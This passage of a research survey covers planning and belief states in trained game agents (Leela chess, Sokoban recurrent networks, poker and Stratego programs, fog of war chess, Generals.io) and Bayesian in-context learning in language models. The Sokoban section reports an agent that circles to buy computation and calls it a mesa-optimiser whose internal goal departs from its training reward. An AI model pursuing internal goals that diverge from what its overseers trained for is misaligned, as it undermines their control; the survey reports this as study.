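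Sandmann and colleagues repeated the three tests for look-ahead on the forgotten puzzles. Patching produced the same pattern as in the solved puzzles, with somewhat smaller effects. Removing the one important weight in L12H12 still reduced the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of cases. The probe predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. So the look-ahead was still there and still made the right move more likely, but not likely enough for the network to choose it.

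Look-ahead may not have found every one of these moves. The researchers cut the L12H12 connection in puzzles where patching showed look-ahead and the right move still ranked first just before the final layer. The move lost first place in 30% of them. In the rest, other connections or simpler patterns were enough to keep it there.

To find out what displaced the right moves, they scored each layer's policy on concepts from an old version of Stockfish, such as the safety of the player's own king. If $c(s)$ is the score for a concept in position $s$, and move $m$ leads to position $s_m$, then the layer's preference for that concept is

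$$\Delta c_\ell=\sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,\big[c(s_m)-c(s)\big],$$

the average change in the score when moves are drawn from layer $\ell$'s policy $\pi_\ell$. Early and middle layers favoured moves that create threats and expose the opponent's king. Later layers increasingly favoured moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

Sandmann and colleagues tested whether this shift was responsible by steering the network, adding a fixed set of numbers (a vector) to its activations. They used ordinary positions to find a vector that would make the network give less weight to the opponent's threats, and added it in layer 13. The network then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, its success rate rose from 88.6% to about 92.4%, with 519 puzzles gained and 129 lost. Random vectors did much worse, so the improvement depended on which vector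 was added.

Steering also solved 34% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before, which weakens the steering result as evidence about the cause. By the paper's percentages, these puzzles make up nearly half of the 519 gains. Steering the network towards attack will help on puzzles whose answers are mostly attacking moves, whether or not a middle layer had already found the answer. It is still plausible that a learned preference for safe moves displaces many of the right answers, but the researchers have not traced how the network implements that preference, and they ran their causal tests on only one network.

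The training objective does not seem to be the cause. When the researchers ran the search that normally produces Leela's training targets, it gave the right move 93.1% of its visits on average, so a network that matched its targets in these positions would have played the right move. Sandmann and colleagues suggest that the preference for safety works well in the positions Leela usually trains on, and carries over to rare ones where it does harm. The final layer still improves play overall, by almost 600 Elo points in their tournament. Leela's usual tree search also recovers the forgotten puzzles, but it needs more search than it would with the previous layer's policy.

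Finding a calculation inside a network is therefore not enough to predict what the network will do, because the calculation can be correct and influence the output without deciding the move. For the same reason, a wrong move does not show that the network failed to find the right one.

### Sokoban and extra internal steps

Leela learned from the results of searches, so its training may have pushed it towards look-ahead. Networks that play Sokoban can be used to test whether look-ahead develops without that help. In Sokoban, the player walks around a grid and pushes boxes onto marked targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one push into a corner can make a level impossible to finish. The player sees the whole grid and every move has a predictable outcome, so the only difficulty is deciding what to do. That problem is PSPACE-complete in general, like the clause game.

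In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza et al., 2019), a DeepMind team that included two of BAMCP's developers trained a recurrent network on Sokoban levels with four boxes in a walled space of 8 by 8 squares. The network's memory has the same layout as the board and consists of three layers, each storing 32 numbers for every square and combining information mainly from neighbouring squares. Before each move, the network runs through all three layers three times, so nine layers of computation come between seeing the board and acting. The memory then carries over to the next move. Nothing in the design requires the network to simulate moves, and it learned from reward alone, mostly for placing boxes and finishing levels.

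After a billion steps of training, the recurrent network solved 99% of new levels. A large network without memory solved 96%, and a network designed to simulate future moves solved 84%. The recurrent network had trained on levels with four boxes, and its performance fell by only 3.5% on levels with seven.

Guez and colleagues then made trained networks stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. The board did not change, so waiting gave the network more time to compute but no new information. It solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels. An ordinary LSTM, whose memory has no spatial layout, did not improve with waiting. The researchers took these results as signs of planning, but Bush, Chung and colleagues pointed out in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that complicated rules of thumb might produce the same behaviour.

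### Reading and editing the plans

Bush and colleagues looked for the plan itself in a network of the same design. They trained a probe to predict, for each square, whether the agent would push a box off it and, if so, in which direction it would next do so. A second probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square. The probes used only the 32 numbers stored for that square in one layer, and did far better than probes that received the board instead. Their predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

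The routes changed as the network computed. When Bush and colleagues held the agent still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra runs through its layers, the predictions became steadily more accurate. In some examples the network first laid out an obvious route, then replaced it with a longer one when the first turned out to be blocked. Routes grew forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, and several grew at once.

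Next, the researchers edited the plans. They built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. Without edits, the agent took the short route. The researchers added the probe's direction for "never" to the memory of squares on the short route and, at the start of the long route, a direction towards that route. An edit succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. The table compares the success rate of these edits with that of random directions of similar size.

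| Layer edited | Agent's route | Random edit | Box's route | Random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random edits succeeded surprisingly often in some cases, and their success varied greatly between sets of directions, so disturbing the short route is sometimes enough to make the agent avoid it. Edits along the probes' directions still worked much better. The plans also became readable during training at about the same time as the network began to benefit from extra steps.

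In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues ran similar tests on difficult standard levels. Their probe predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance. Making the agent wait six steps raised its success rate on medium levels by 4.7%. On the levels it solved only with the wait, the agent had otherwise been pushing its first box onto a target about four steps too early, which suggests that it had acted before its plan was complete.

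At the start of a level, the network sometimes walked in a small circle without touching a box, even though every step reduced its reward. Most of this circling seems to be a learned way of getting extra time to compute. The network's plan improved faster during these circles than at comparable moments elsewhere, and forcing it to wait for six steps removed about 75% of the early circles. When the researchers trained new networks with a smaller penalty for waiting than for moving, those networks replaced many of the circling steps with waiting.

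### How the network builds a path

At that stage, Taufeeque and colleagues had found good evidence of plans but not of search, which they defined as producing several plans, evaluating them and choosing the best. They had low confidence in this negative conclusion. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) later traced how the weights build a plan and found something closer to search.

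They found they could read the plan without a probe. Of the 96 numbers that the three layers store for each square, 59 help represent future movement. A high value in a "box right" number, for example, means a box on that square will go right. Some of these numbers hold near-term moves and others hold later ones, so the network can plan for two boxes to cross the same square in different directions. Erasing what the 59 numbers carried over from earlier steps cut the success rate by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 cut it by 10.5%. Editing the numbers for box and agent movement changed the agent's next action as intended in 88.1% of cases.

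A path starts as a few active squares beside a box or a target. The weights between neighbouring squares then extend it, forwards from the box and backwards from the target. They extend it more strongly in a straight line than around a corner, so the path turns mainly when it cannot go straight. Walls produce negative values, which stop it. Because the weights work in both directions, a negative value at a dead end also spreads back along the path and erases it. Another branch can then grow. In one level, a path growing back from the target went straight past the correct turning, met a wall, turned and met another wall. The negative value spread back to the turning, and the network found the right route. When the researchers forced the values at the second wall to be positive, the planned path went through the wall.

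If two routes are possible, both can be active at once. Active directions on a square suppress each other until only the strongest remains. When the researchers removed the weights that cause this suppression, both routes stayed active. The network can therefore hold competing partial plans and select one, which the 2024 study could not show.

However, the network's way of choosing a route differs from the Bellman equation. Training penalised the agent for every step, but the path values do not record a route's length. The network usually chooses short routes because they connect a box to a target first, and the researchers used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes. Taufeeque and colleagues call the network a mesa-optimiser, a term from AI safety for a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning. Its internal goal differs slightly from the training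 reward because it leaves out path length, but they regard the difference as harmless.

The evidence for look-ahead is stronger in the Sokoban network than in Leela. In Leela, researchers located information about later moves and some of the connections that carry it. In the Sokoban network, researchers identified weights that represent how a push changes a box's position, showed how those weights build and erase paths, and found the same main parts in four other networks trained from different random starting weights.

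### How far ahead the networks can look

Leela has 15 layers for each decision and, in the version that Jenner and colleagues studied, no memory of earlier positions. Any look-ahead has to fit into those layers and start again at the next move. The probes' accuracy falls for the fifth and seventh moves, which is consistent with such a limit, though the probes may also miss information that the network stores in a more complicated form. Adding layers may not be enough to extend the look-ahead. In the chess networks that Ruoss and colleagues trained, the benefit of extra layers levelled off at around eight when the number of weights stayed the same.

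The Sokoban network has only nine layers per move, but it can continue an unfinished plan on the next move. Taufeeque and colleagues' recurrent network solved 76.6% of medium levels, while a network without memory but with more than twice as many weights solved 59.4%. A smaller recurrent network, with one layer that ran once per move, also formed plans and benefited from waiting, but its plans were less reliable for distant moves.

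In the 2024 study, extra waiting steps helped only up to a point, and success began to fall slightly after 16. The researchers also replaced the network's output stage, which worked only on boards of the original size, so that they could test it on larger boards with long zig-zag corridors. It solved these levels at sizes up to 15 by 15 squares but failed at 16 by 16 and above, however long it waited. The later study showed that the network's path-extending weights were too weak to keep such a long path active. Multiplying them by 1.2 let the network solve zig-zags of up to 25 by 25, and a factor of 1.4 let it solve a 40-by-40 level. The weights a network learns in training can therefore limit its look-ahead, as can its number of layers or steps.

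An explicit search can store an exact copy of each position it examines and, given enough time and memory, continue until it finds a solution. Guez and colleagues compared learned look-ahead with search on levels that an earlier trained network had failed to solve in ten attempts. Their best recurrent network for harder levels, which had nine layers and ran through them once per move, solved 80% in under 48 minutes. A tree search guided by a smaller recurrent network solved 94% but took ten hours.

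The reviewer said that the bandit agents of Mikulik and colleagues could not use look-ahead. If the remark was about recurrent networks in general, it was therefore wrong. The Sokoban agents had no search program to imitate and learned to look ahead from reward alone, as the bandit agents had learned to explore. The reviewer may still have been right about the bandit agents, which were ordinary LSTMs. In Sokoban, an LSTM without a spatial memory solved only 74% of the standard levels, even with three layers and three runs per move.

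## Poker, Stratego and fog of war chess: beliefs that depend on strategies

In Sokoban the player sees everything and has no opponent, whereas poker players hide cards from each other and try to work out what each other's bets mean. A belief state is enough for a single agent to choose its move because the rest of its world follows fixed probabilities. An opponent who adapts to the agent doesn't, so even a correct belief may not be enough to determine the right move.

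### A bluffing game with one bet

Suppose the pot holds 1 chip and one player, the bettor, may bet 1 more. The bettor has the winning hand half the time and knows when it does. If the bettor does not bet, the winning hand takes the pot. If the bettor bets, the other player can fold, which gives the bettor the pot, or call by adding 1 chip, in which case the winning hand takes all 3 chips.

The bettor always bets a winning hand, and bluffs with a losing one with frequency $b$. Winning bets then make up half of all deals and bluffs make up $b/2$, so by Bayes' rule the probability that a bet is a bluff is

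$$q=\frac{b/2}{1/2+b/2}=\frac{b}{1+b}.$$

Calling gains 2 chips against a bluff and loses 1 otherwise, so it is worth $2q-(1-q)=3q-1$ on average. Folding is worth 0. If the bettor's $b$ never changed, the caller would face a single-agent decision and should call if $q$ is above 1/3 and fold if it is below.

But the bettor can change $b$ in response to the caller. If the caller calls with frequency $c$, a bluff gains 1 chip when the caller folds and loses 1 when the caller calls, so it wins $1-2c$ chips on average. The bettor therefore does best by never bluffing when $c>1/2$ and by bluffing with every losing hand when $c<1/2$. The only Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, is $b=1/2$ and $c=1/2$. The caller's belief is then 1/3, and calling and folding are both worth 0.

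When two actions tie in a single-agent problem, the agent can choose either. But here, if the caller always folds, the bettor can bluff with every losing hand and collect 1 chip per deal. If the caller always calls, the bettor can stop bluffing and win 2 chips on half the deals, which also averages 1 per deal. Calling half the time limits the bettor to an average of 0.75. The caller cannot work out that frequency from the belief or from the values of calling and folding, because it depends on what a bluff would be worth to the bettor.

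The same difficulty arises in training. Garrido-Merchán (2026) notes in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that programmers often treat the other players as part of the environment, which is correct only if those players' strategies stay fixed during training. Ortega and colleagues' argument that meta-training leads to Bayes-optimal behaviour depends on a fixed distribution of tasks, but in self-play the opponent is part of the task and changes with every update. If the caller folds too often, the bettor learns to bluff every time. The caller then learns to call every time, the bettor stops bluffing, and the caller goes back to folding. The policy can cycle like this indefinitely and be easy to beat at every stage.

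### Public belief states

Game researchers use a larger kind of belief state that makes search possible again. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) explains it with a simple card game in which two players each receive one of 52 cards and can fold, call or raise. In a second version of the game, the players cannot look at their own cards. On each turn, a player announces the probability of each action for each possible card, and a referee who can see the cards draws an action using the probabilities for that player's actual card. After every action, both players can update the probabilities for both hidden cards by Bayes' rule.

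The second game has no private information, and it is strategically the same as the first if the players know each other's strategies. Its position, called a public belief state, consists of the public actions and 104 probabilities, one for each card each player might hold. A move is also much larger than in the first game, since it consists of 156 probabilities, one for each action with each card.

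In the bluffing game, the only private information is whether the bettor's hand wins, so the public belief state after a bet is just $q$. If the caller responds to it as well as possible, the bettor's average winnings are

$$\frac{1+b}{2}\ \text{ if } b\le\tfrac12,\qquad 1-\frac b2\ \text{ if } b\ge\tfrac12 .$$

They peak at 0.75 when $b=1/2$, so a program can find the right bluffing frequency by search if it recalculates the position's value after the bet for each $b$ it considers. An ordinary chess search would store one value for "bet with a losing hand". At equilibrium that value is 0, the same as for not betting, so every frequency would look equally good. This is why Brown and colleagues say that the value of an action can depend on the probability of choosing it.

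### DeepStack and ReBeL

In two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, each player has one of 1,326 possible two-card private hands and can bet almost any amount over four rounds. The game has more than $10^{160}$ decision points. Many earlier programs solved a simplified game in advance and translated each real situation into it. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) introduced a program that works out a new strategy each time it has to act.

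DeepStack stores two lists between decisions. The first gives the probability that it would hold each hand, given how it has played so far. The second gives, for each hand the opponent might hold, how much the opponent could expect to win with it. DeepStack doesn't carry a belief about the opponent's hand from one decision to the next. Instead, it looks for a strategy that allows the opponent no more than the stored amounts. In the bluffing game, the bettor's equilibrium amounts are 1.5 chips with a winning hand and 0 with a losing one. A caller who calls with frequency $c$ allows the bettor $1+c$ with a winning hand and $1-2c$ with a losing one. The first limit requires $c$ to be at most 1/2 and the second requires it to be at least 1/2, so the stored amounts determine the calling frequency, which the belief of 1/3 could not do.

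DeepStack finds the strategy with counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR). This method plays both sides of the remaining game against each other for many rounds, moving each side towards the actions that would have done better so far, and the average strategy approaches an equilibrium. DeepStack looks only a few actions ahead, and a neural network estimates what each hand is worth from there. The network needs both players' hand probabilities as input, and these change in every round of the calculation, so DeepStack has to run the network again each time. DeepStack also considers only a few bet sizes, which leaves about $10^7$ decision points and lets it finish in under five seconds on one graphics card. Moravčík and colleagues proved that their method approaches an equilibrium as the network's errors shrink and the number of rounds grows, but the proof does not cover the restriction on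 bet sizes.

DeepStack played 44,852 hands against 33 professionals and won 492 thousandths of a big blind (a forced bet) per hand. Professionals consider 50 thousandths a sizeable margin. Only 11 players completed the 3,000 hands asked of them, and only the top three won prizes, so some may not have tried very hard. Against the 11 who finished, DeepStack won an estimated 394 thousandths of a big blind per hand, and its lead over ten of them was statistically significant.

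Moravčík and colleagues also tested DeepStack against an automated opponent that had access to its probabilities for every action and looked for ways to exploit them. This opponent beat earlier programs, including leading ones from the 2016 computer poker competition, by more than three big blinds per hand, four times what a player loses by folding every hand, but it lost to DeepStack. It chose each move on the assumption that nobody would bet again afterward, so a more sophisticated opponent might still find a weakness.

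ReBeL, Brown and colleagues' program, also searches during training. It plays against itself from one public belief state to the next, and each search provides a training example for its value network, much as in AlphaGo Zero. In two-player games with no hidden information, the method is close to AlphaZero. When Brown and colleagues trained the value network on random beliefs instead, it learned nothing useful. DeepStack also trained on randomly generated situations, but its developers used expert knowledge of poker to guide the selection.

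ReBeL cannot compute the true public belief state during play because it does not have access to the opponent's strategy. If it assumed that the opponent plays the strategy its own solver found, tiny errors in that strategy could make it play much worse. In the bluffing game, for example, a caller with an estimate of $b=0.499$ would always fold. ReBeL instead stops the solver after a random number of rounds and assumes that everyone plays as in that round. It may then always fold on one occasion and always call on another, but the frequencies are correct on average. ReBeL beat Dong Kim, one of the best specialists in the two-player game, by 165 thousandths of a big blind per hand over 7,500 hands, with a standard error of 69.

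Neither result measures what search adds to a trained network. DeepStack's networks only estimate values, so DeepStack cannot choose an action without searching, and ReBeL's policy network just gives the search a starting point.

Both methods need more computing resources as the number of possible hands grows. A public belief state in Texas hold'em needs 2,652 probabilities, 1,326 for each player. In Stratego, each player can secretly arrange 40 pieces of 12 types in about $1.4\times10^{33}$ ways, too many for any computer to store a probability for each.

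### DeepNash: Stratego without search

A Stratego player wins by capturing the opponent's flag. The players see where the enemy pieces stand but not what they are, until two pieces meet and the weaker one leaves the board. In *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022) judged that existing search methods could not handle so many possible hidden arrangements. Their program, DeepNash, therefore neither searches nor calculates a belief about the opponent's pieces. Its network receives the board, the types each piece could still be, and the last 40 moves, and returns a probability for every move.

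Perolat and colleagues had to stop self-play from going in circles, as it can in the bluffing game. They did this by changing the reward. If $r$ is a player's ordinary reward, the new reward is

$$r-\eta\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}+\eta\log\frac{\pi'(a')}{\pi'_{\text{ref}}(a')},$$

where $\pi$ is the player's policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference policy, the marks denote the opponent, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the effect. Each player pays for choosing an action more often than the reference does and receives whatever the opponent pays. With this change the learning process settles down, though not yet at an equilibrium of the real game. The policy it settles on becomes the new reference, and the process repeats.

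Perolat and colleagues illustrate this with matching pennies, in which one player wants the two coins to match and the other wants them to differ. At equilibrium, both show heads half the time. They started both references at 99.9% heads. The first round settled at 89.6% heads for one player and 26.3% for the other. Repeated rounds provably lead to the equilibrium, but there is no such proof for a large neural network playing Stratego.

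DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games on the website Gravon in April 2022 and reached third place. It also beat every earlier Stratego program it played, winning at least 97% of games overall. The developers of Ataraxos, a later program, give the Gravon result less weight. They point out that most strong players had left the site by then, and that the opponents had no reason to look for repeatable weaknesses because they did not know they were facing a program with a fixed strategy. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, and most of the highest-ranked players who faced it won.

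### Ataraxos: sampled beliefs and one more update

In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025), Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues brought search back to Stratego with Ataraxos, first presented that November. Ataraxos has one network for arranging the pieces, another for choosing moves and estimating results, and a third for beliefs. The first two learn by self-play, with updates that are large and strongly restrained at first, then smaller and less restrained. The belief network then learns from the finished policy's games, which record the true identity of every piece.

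The belief network predicts the hidden pieces one at a time, taking earlier predictions into account, so it can produce a complete, plausible arrangement without listing every possibility. Before each move, Ataraxos draws a sample of these arrangements. For every legal move and each sampled arrangement, it plays out 40 moves with the move network acting for both sides, then uses the same network to estimate the result. It averages these estimates to give each move $a$ a value $\hat q(a)$ between −1 for a loss and 1 for a win.

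Many searches would now play the move with the highest value. Ataraxos treats the values as if they had come from training and makes one more policy update, for the current decision only:

$$\pi_{\text{search}}(a)\ \propto\ \Big[e^{\hat q(a)}\,\rho(a)^{\alpha}\,\pi(a)^{\beta}\Big]^{\frac{1}{\alpha+\beta}} .$$

Here $\pi$ is the move network's policy, and $\rho$ is a simple random policy that picks a piece and then one of its moves. The constants $\alpha=0.002$ and $\beta=0.02$ set how strongly the new policy stays close to each. Suppose both policies give two moves equal probabilities, and the search estimates that the first move's chance of winning is one percentage point higher (a difference of 0.02 in $\hat q$). The update then moves the odds between them from 50–50 to about 71–29. Ataraxos draws its move from the new probabilities, so it still mixes its play.

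The pull towards the network's policy was essential. When Sokota and colleagues set $\beta$ to zero, the same difference of one percentage point gave odds of about 22,000 to 1, and the program's rating fell to 1733, below the 2095 it reached without search. They explain that the search then exploits peculiarities of the move network that other opponents do not share. This is much the same mistake as always folding in the bluffing game because folding looks very slightly better.

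In 2025, Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion whom Sokota and colleagues call the most decorated Stratego player ever. It won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt, and had three weeks to look for weaknesses. The program also won 38 of 40 demonstration games at that year's world championship. Its training cost less than \$8,000 and used about a thirtieth as many games as that of DeepNash, which cost an estimated \$3 million to \$4.5 million to train.

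### What search adds to Ataraxos

Sokota and colleagues also tested the trained networks without search in several games. Barrage is a short form of Stratego with eight pieces per player. Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other hints. In dou dizhu, two players team up against a third. The strongest earlier dou dizhu program was PerfectDou.

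| Game and measure | Network alone | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Stratego, Elo | 2095 | 2218 |
| Barrage, score against Niemeijer | 55% | 67% |
| Hanabi, two players, perfect games | 69.6% | 77.5% |
| Hanabi, five players, perfect games | 26.8% | 58.1% |
| Dou dizhu, average points against PerfectDou | 0.152 | 0.199 |

Search made Stratego moves take about 300 times as long, 1.26 seconds instead of 0.004, and raised the rating by 123 points. On the usual scale, that is an expected score of 67% against the network alone. A search of 0.26 seconds raised the rating by 74 points. When the researchers replaced the learned beliefs with those suited to an opponent who moves at random, the gain shrank to 53, so good beliefs probably account for a large part of it, although the margins of error overlap slightly.

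AlphaGo Zero gained 2,130 rating points from search, but this is hard to compare with Ataraxos's gain. Good Stratego players have to randomise, so weaker players win more often than in Go, which narrows the rating gaps between players. Ataraxos's search also imitates only a single training step, while AlphaGo Zero's search tree keeps growing. Sokota and colleagues acknowledge that this limits the possible gain and suggest that a better search could keep improving play with more time.

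The network was already very strong without search. In Barrage it won 50-game series against three of the world's four top-ranked players, including Niemeijer, whom it beat 26 to 21 with 3 draws. With search it beat Niemeijer 31 to 14 with 5 draws. Fifty games are too few for that difference to be conclusive, though Niemeijer had the advantage of having already studied the program's style. The full Stratego network never played Niemeijer without search. If the ratings carry over to human opponents, lowering the program's rating by 123 points would reduce its 85% score to about 74%, so the network alone would probably have won too.

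The effect is much larger in Hanabi. In the five-player game, one searching player raised the share of perfect games from 26.8% to 39.2%. Each additional searching player added less, and the fifth added only about one percentage point. One possible reason is that scores were by then close to the maximum. Another is that the belief network learned what hints mean from players who did not search, so its guesses may become less accurate as more players search. Still, having every player search gave the best result for every number of players from two to five.

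### Obscuro: leaving out what both players know to be false

In fog of war chess, players see only the squares their own pieces can move to, and win by capturing the king. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2026) describes Obscuro, a program for this game that relies entirely on search during play.

The poker methods start from every position that the two players cannot rule out together. This includes positions that one player knows to be false, if the other might still consider them possible, or might think that the first player does. These chains of beliefs about beliefs grow very long in fog of war chess. Zhang and Sandholm show two positions, each after two moves by both sides, that look unrelated but are connected by nine levels of "I think that you think". A player may have to consider a million positions, while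 the poker methods would need a set that can reach $10^{18}$.

Obscuro keeps a complete list of the positions that fit its own observations, and samples at most a few hundred of them for each move. It adds these to the tree left over from its previous search, then removes every position for which it can infer that the opponent knows Obscuro has ruled it out. This keeps enough of the opponent's uncertainty for Obscuro to bluff. It repeatedly calculates an approximate equilibrium with a form of CFR and extends the tree toward positions that play might reach under that equilibrium. Stockfish evaluates the new positions as if both players could see everything. When time runs out, Obscuro chooses a move according to the calculated probabilities.

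Dropping positions this way can occasionally lose something that matters, so the method has no general guarantee. Obscuro also samples positions uniformly, regardless of how likely the opponent is to have reached them. Its list is therefore only part of a belief state, because it contains possible positions without learned probabilities. Zhang and Sandholm suggest modeling the opponent as an improvement.

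The program still beat the top-ranked human by 16 games to 4 and won 97 of 100 games against other players. It scored 85.1% in 1,000 games against the best earlier program. The games against humans were all fast, with three minutes per player plus two seconds per move, as is usual for this variant.

Zhang and Sandholm then changed one part at a time. The table shows the full program's score against each changed version.

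| Change | Full program's score |
|---|---|
| Much simpler evaluation of positions | 81.9% |
| Fewer limits on random choice between moves | 70.2% |
| Strategies in some related situations fixed in advance | 58.0% |
| Both sides explore when the tree grows | 53.3% |
| Equal weights for the starting positions | 53.3% |

The evaluation mattered most, and it comes from a trained network, so Obscuro relies on learning as well as search. But even with the simple evaluation, which counted only pieces and visible squares, the new search scored 55% against the earlier program.

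The second row is consistent with the bluffing example, where the caller has to randomise. An approximate equilibrium gives some probability to plain mistakes, and removing these evidently helped more than exact mixing. The full program therefore considers at most its three most probable moves, and mixes them only when it calculates that this is safe. DeepNash also discards improbable moves to avoid such mistakes. The third row fits the bluffing example better, because how often to bluff depends on what the bettor does with winning hands. A program that fixes its play in one situation may be unable to play well in another that looks the same to the opponent.

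More time per move helped throughout, but with diminishing returns. Doubling it from a sixteenth to an eighth of a second added about 45 Elo points, and doubling it from 8 to 16 seconds added about 16.

### Generals.io: superhuman play from a network alone

The clearest case against the need for search comes from Generals.io, an online strategy game in which players expand armies across a grid and try to find and capture the enemy's general. Players see only their own cells and the neighbouring ones, plus each side's total land and troops. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a transformer with 15 million weights for seven days on four GPUs. It played only against its current self, and its reward depended only on whether it won or lost.

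The agent beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and by 32 to 18. It finished first in all ten weekly rankings during a two-month run on the public site. The network gives a probability for each move, and the program uses these to choose a move without simulating any continuation. Each turn took about 32 milliseconds on a laptop processor, which is enough time for little more than one forward pass.

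So a network without search can outplay the best people at a large game with hidden information. How much this shows about look-ahead is less clear, because Generals.io allows only half a second per turn, which gives humans almost no time to calculate either. Straka and colleagues did not test whether search would have made the agent stronger, although the agent used only about a fifteenth of the available time. The two strongest humans still won more than a quarter of their games against it, and the match scores do not measure its distance from an equilibrium.

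Its memory is also quite different from that of the bandit agents. The transformer carries nothing over from one turn to the next. Ordinary program code records which cells the agent has seen, where it has found castles and generals, and the last enemy army seen on each cell and how long ago that was. The code also supplies changes in army sizes over the last seven turns and the enemy's total land and troops over the last 512 turns. Training games averaged about 730 turns. The network therefore learned to use a summary of the past that the developers had chosen.

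DeepNash and Ataraxos also rely on hand-built summaries. Ataraxos's summary includes the 32 most recent moves and a record of which pieces have threatened, avoided or protected others. Sokota and colleagues found that their belief network did much better for the same amount of computation when it learned directly from the sequence of positions. They found that the move network gained too little from this to justify the extra time and memory.

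Straka and colleagues found something resembling a learned belief. One of the network's 56 attention heads concentrates on the area where the enemy general is likely to be. After the first contact with the enemy, but before the agent has seen the general, the head's strongest attention falls on the correct three-by-three block of cells 32% of the time, and on that block or a neighbouring one 79% of the time. Random guessing would give 1.6% and 12%. The researchers do not claim that the agent relies on this head, since they picked the one that did this best and did not alter it to see whether the agent's moves changed. They also did not compare its attention with the correct probabilities, so it may be a rough guide to the general's location rather than a belief state in the strict sense.

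## Language models: reasoning text as extra computation

The Generals.io network works from a summary of the past that its developers designed, but a language model receives the past as text. The language model's weights stay fixed while people use it, so anything it learns about a new task has to come from its context, meaning the instructions, observations and earlier actions available when it responds. That makes it a memory-based agent, like the networks trained on bandits, though it can use every word that fits in its context, whereas an LSTM has to fit its history into a fixed number of memory cells.

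A full history differs from a belief state in that the model still has to summarize it. For example, a list of 100 bandit pulls contains the number of successes on each arm, but the model has to count them again each time it chooses. It can, however, write notes before it acts. These become part of the context, so the model can use more computation on a hard decision than on an easy one.

### In-context learning as Bayesian inference

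Language models learn mainly by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, in a vast collection of text. The text comes from many sources, such as recipes, court rulings and chess records, and a good predictor has to infer the source from what it has read so far. If $Z$ stands for the hidden source and $D$ for the text so far, the ideal prediction of the next token $y$ is

$$p(y\mid D)=\int p(y\mid Z,D)\,p(Z\mid D)\,dZ ,$$

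an average over what each source would produce, weighted by how probable that source is given the text. In-context learning means picking up a task from examples in the prompt, with no change to the weights. On this account, it is Bayesian inference about which task the examples come from. The argument is the one Ortega and colleagues made for meta-training, except that nobody designed the distribution of tasks. As *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (2026) points out, the model learns the left-hand side directly, so training settles the balance between prior and evidence and a user cannot adjust it.

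Xie and colleagues formalized the claim in 2022 for an ideal predictor trained on a mixture of simple random processes. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) notes that their result depends on assumptions about how regular and distinguishable those processes are, and does not cover arbitrary prompts in ordinary language. Small transformers trained on artificial tasks with known answers come close to the exact Bayesian predictions. Bad predictions alone would not refute the claim, because even an ideal Bayesian predictor has some uncertainty, which shrinks as the context grows. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) separates the error due to this uncertainty from the error due to the model's distance from the ideal predictor.

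General-purpose language models fail some stricter tests. A Bayesian's forecasts have to fit together over time. In the coin example from meta-training, the ideal forecast after two heads was 3/4. Another head would raise it to 4/5, and a tail would lower it to 3/5. The average of the two possible new forecasts is

$$\tfrac34\cdot\tfrac45+\tfrac14\cdot\tfrac35=\tfrac34 ,$$

the same as the current one, because a Bayesian can't expect to change its mind in a particular direction. Mathematicians call this the martingale property. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) explains that if a series of predictions has it, the predictions amount to beliefs about some hidden quantity, even if nobody put that quantity into the model. Falck, Wang and Holmes derived a test from this property in 2024, and *Learning Source Structure* (2026) notes that they found violations in language models.

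The order of the tosses should not affect the forecast either, but language models weight evidence differently depending on where it appears. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) argues that the predictions are Bayesian when averaged over all possible orders of the evidence, but not for the particular order the model sees. The trained bandit networks may also have remembered the order of past results, but this hardly affected their output.

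### Beliefs stated in words

These tests concern the model's next-token predictions. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) asked models to state their beliefs as numbers, and compared immediate answers with answers given after written reasoning.

The researchers first looked for sets of bets, priced at the model's own odds, that would lose the model money whatever happened. If a model gives 60% to one outcome and 50% to the only alternative, someone could sell it both bets for 1.10 and pay back 1.00. When they asked related questions in separate conversations, they usually found such bets in more than half of the cases. Within one conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one case in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. The models could keep their numbers consistent if the earlier ones were in their context.

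The main test used invented worlds with eight classes of protein and six possible experiments. The prompt gave the prior and all the probabilities needed to apply Bayes' rule. The model chose experiments and updated its beliefs, and a Bayesian program did the same in a separate run. Without reasoning, all five models finished with a probability for the correct class at least 30 percentage points below the program's. With reasoning, the three models that supported it came close to the exact posterior, and Gemma 4 31B matched the program throughout. Most of the remaining errors were in arithmetic.

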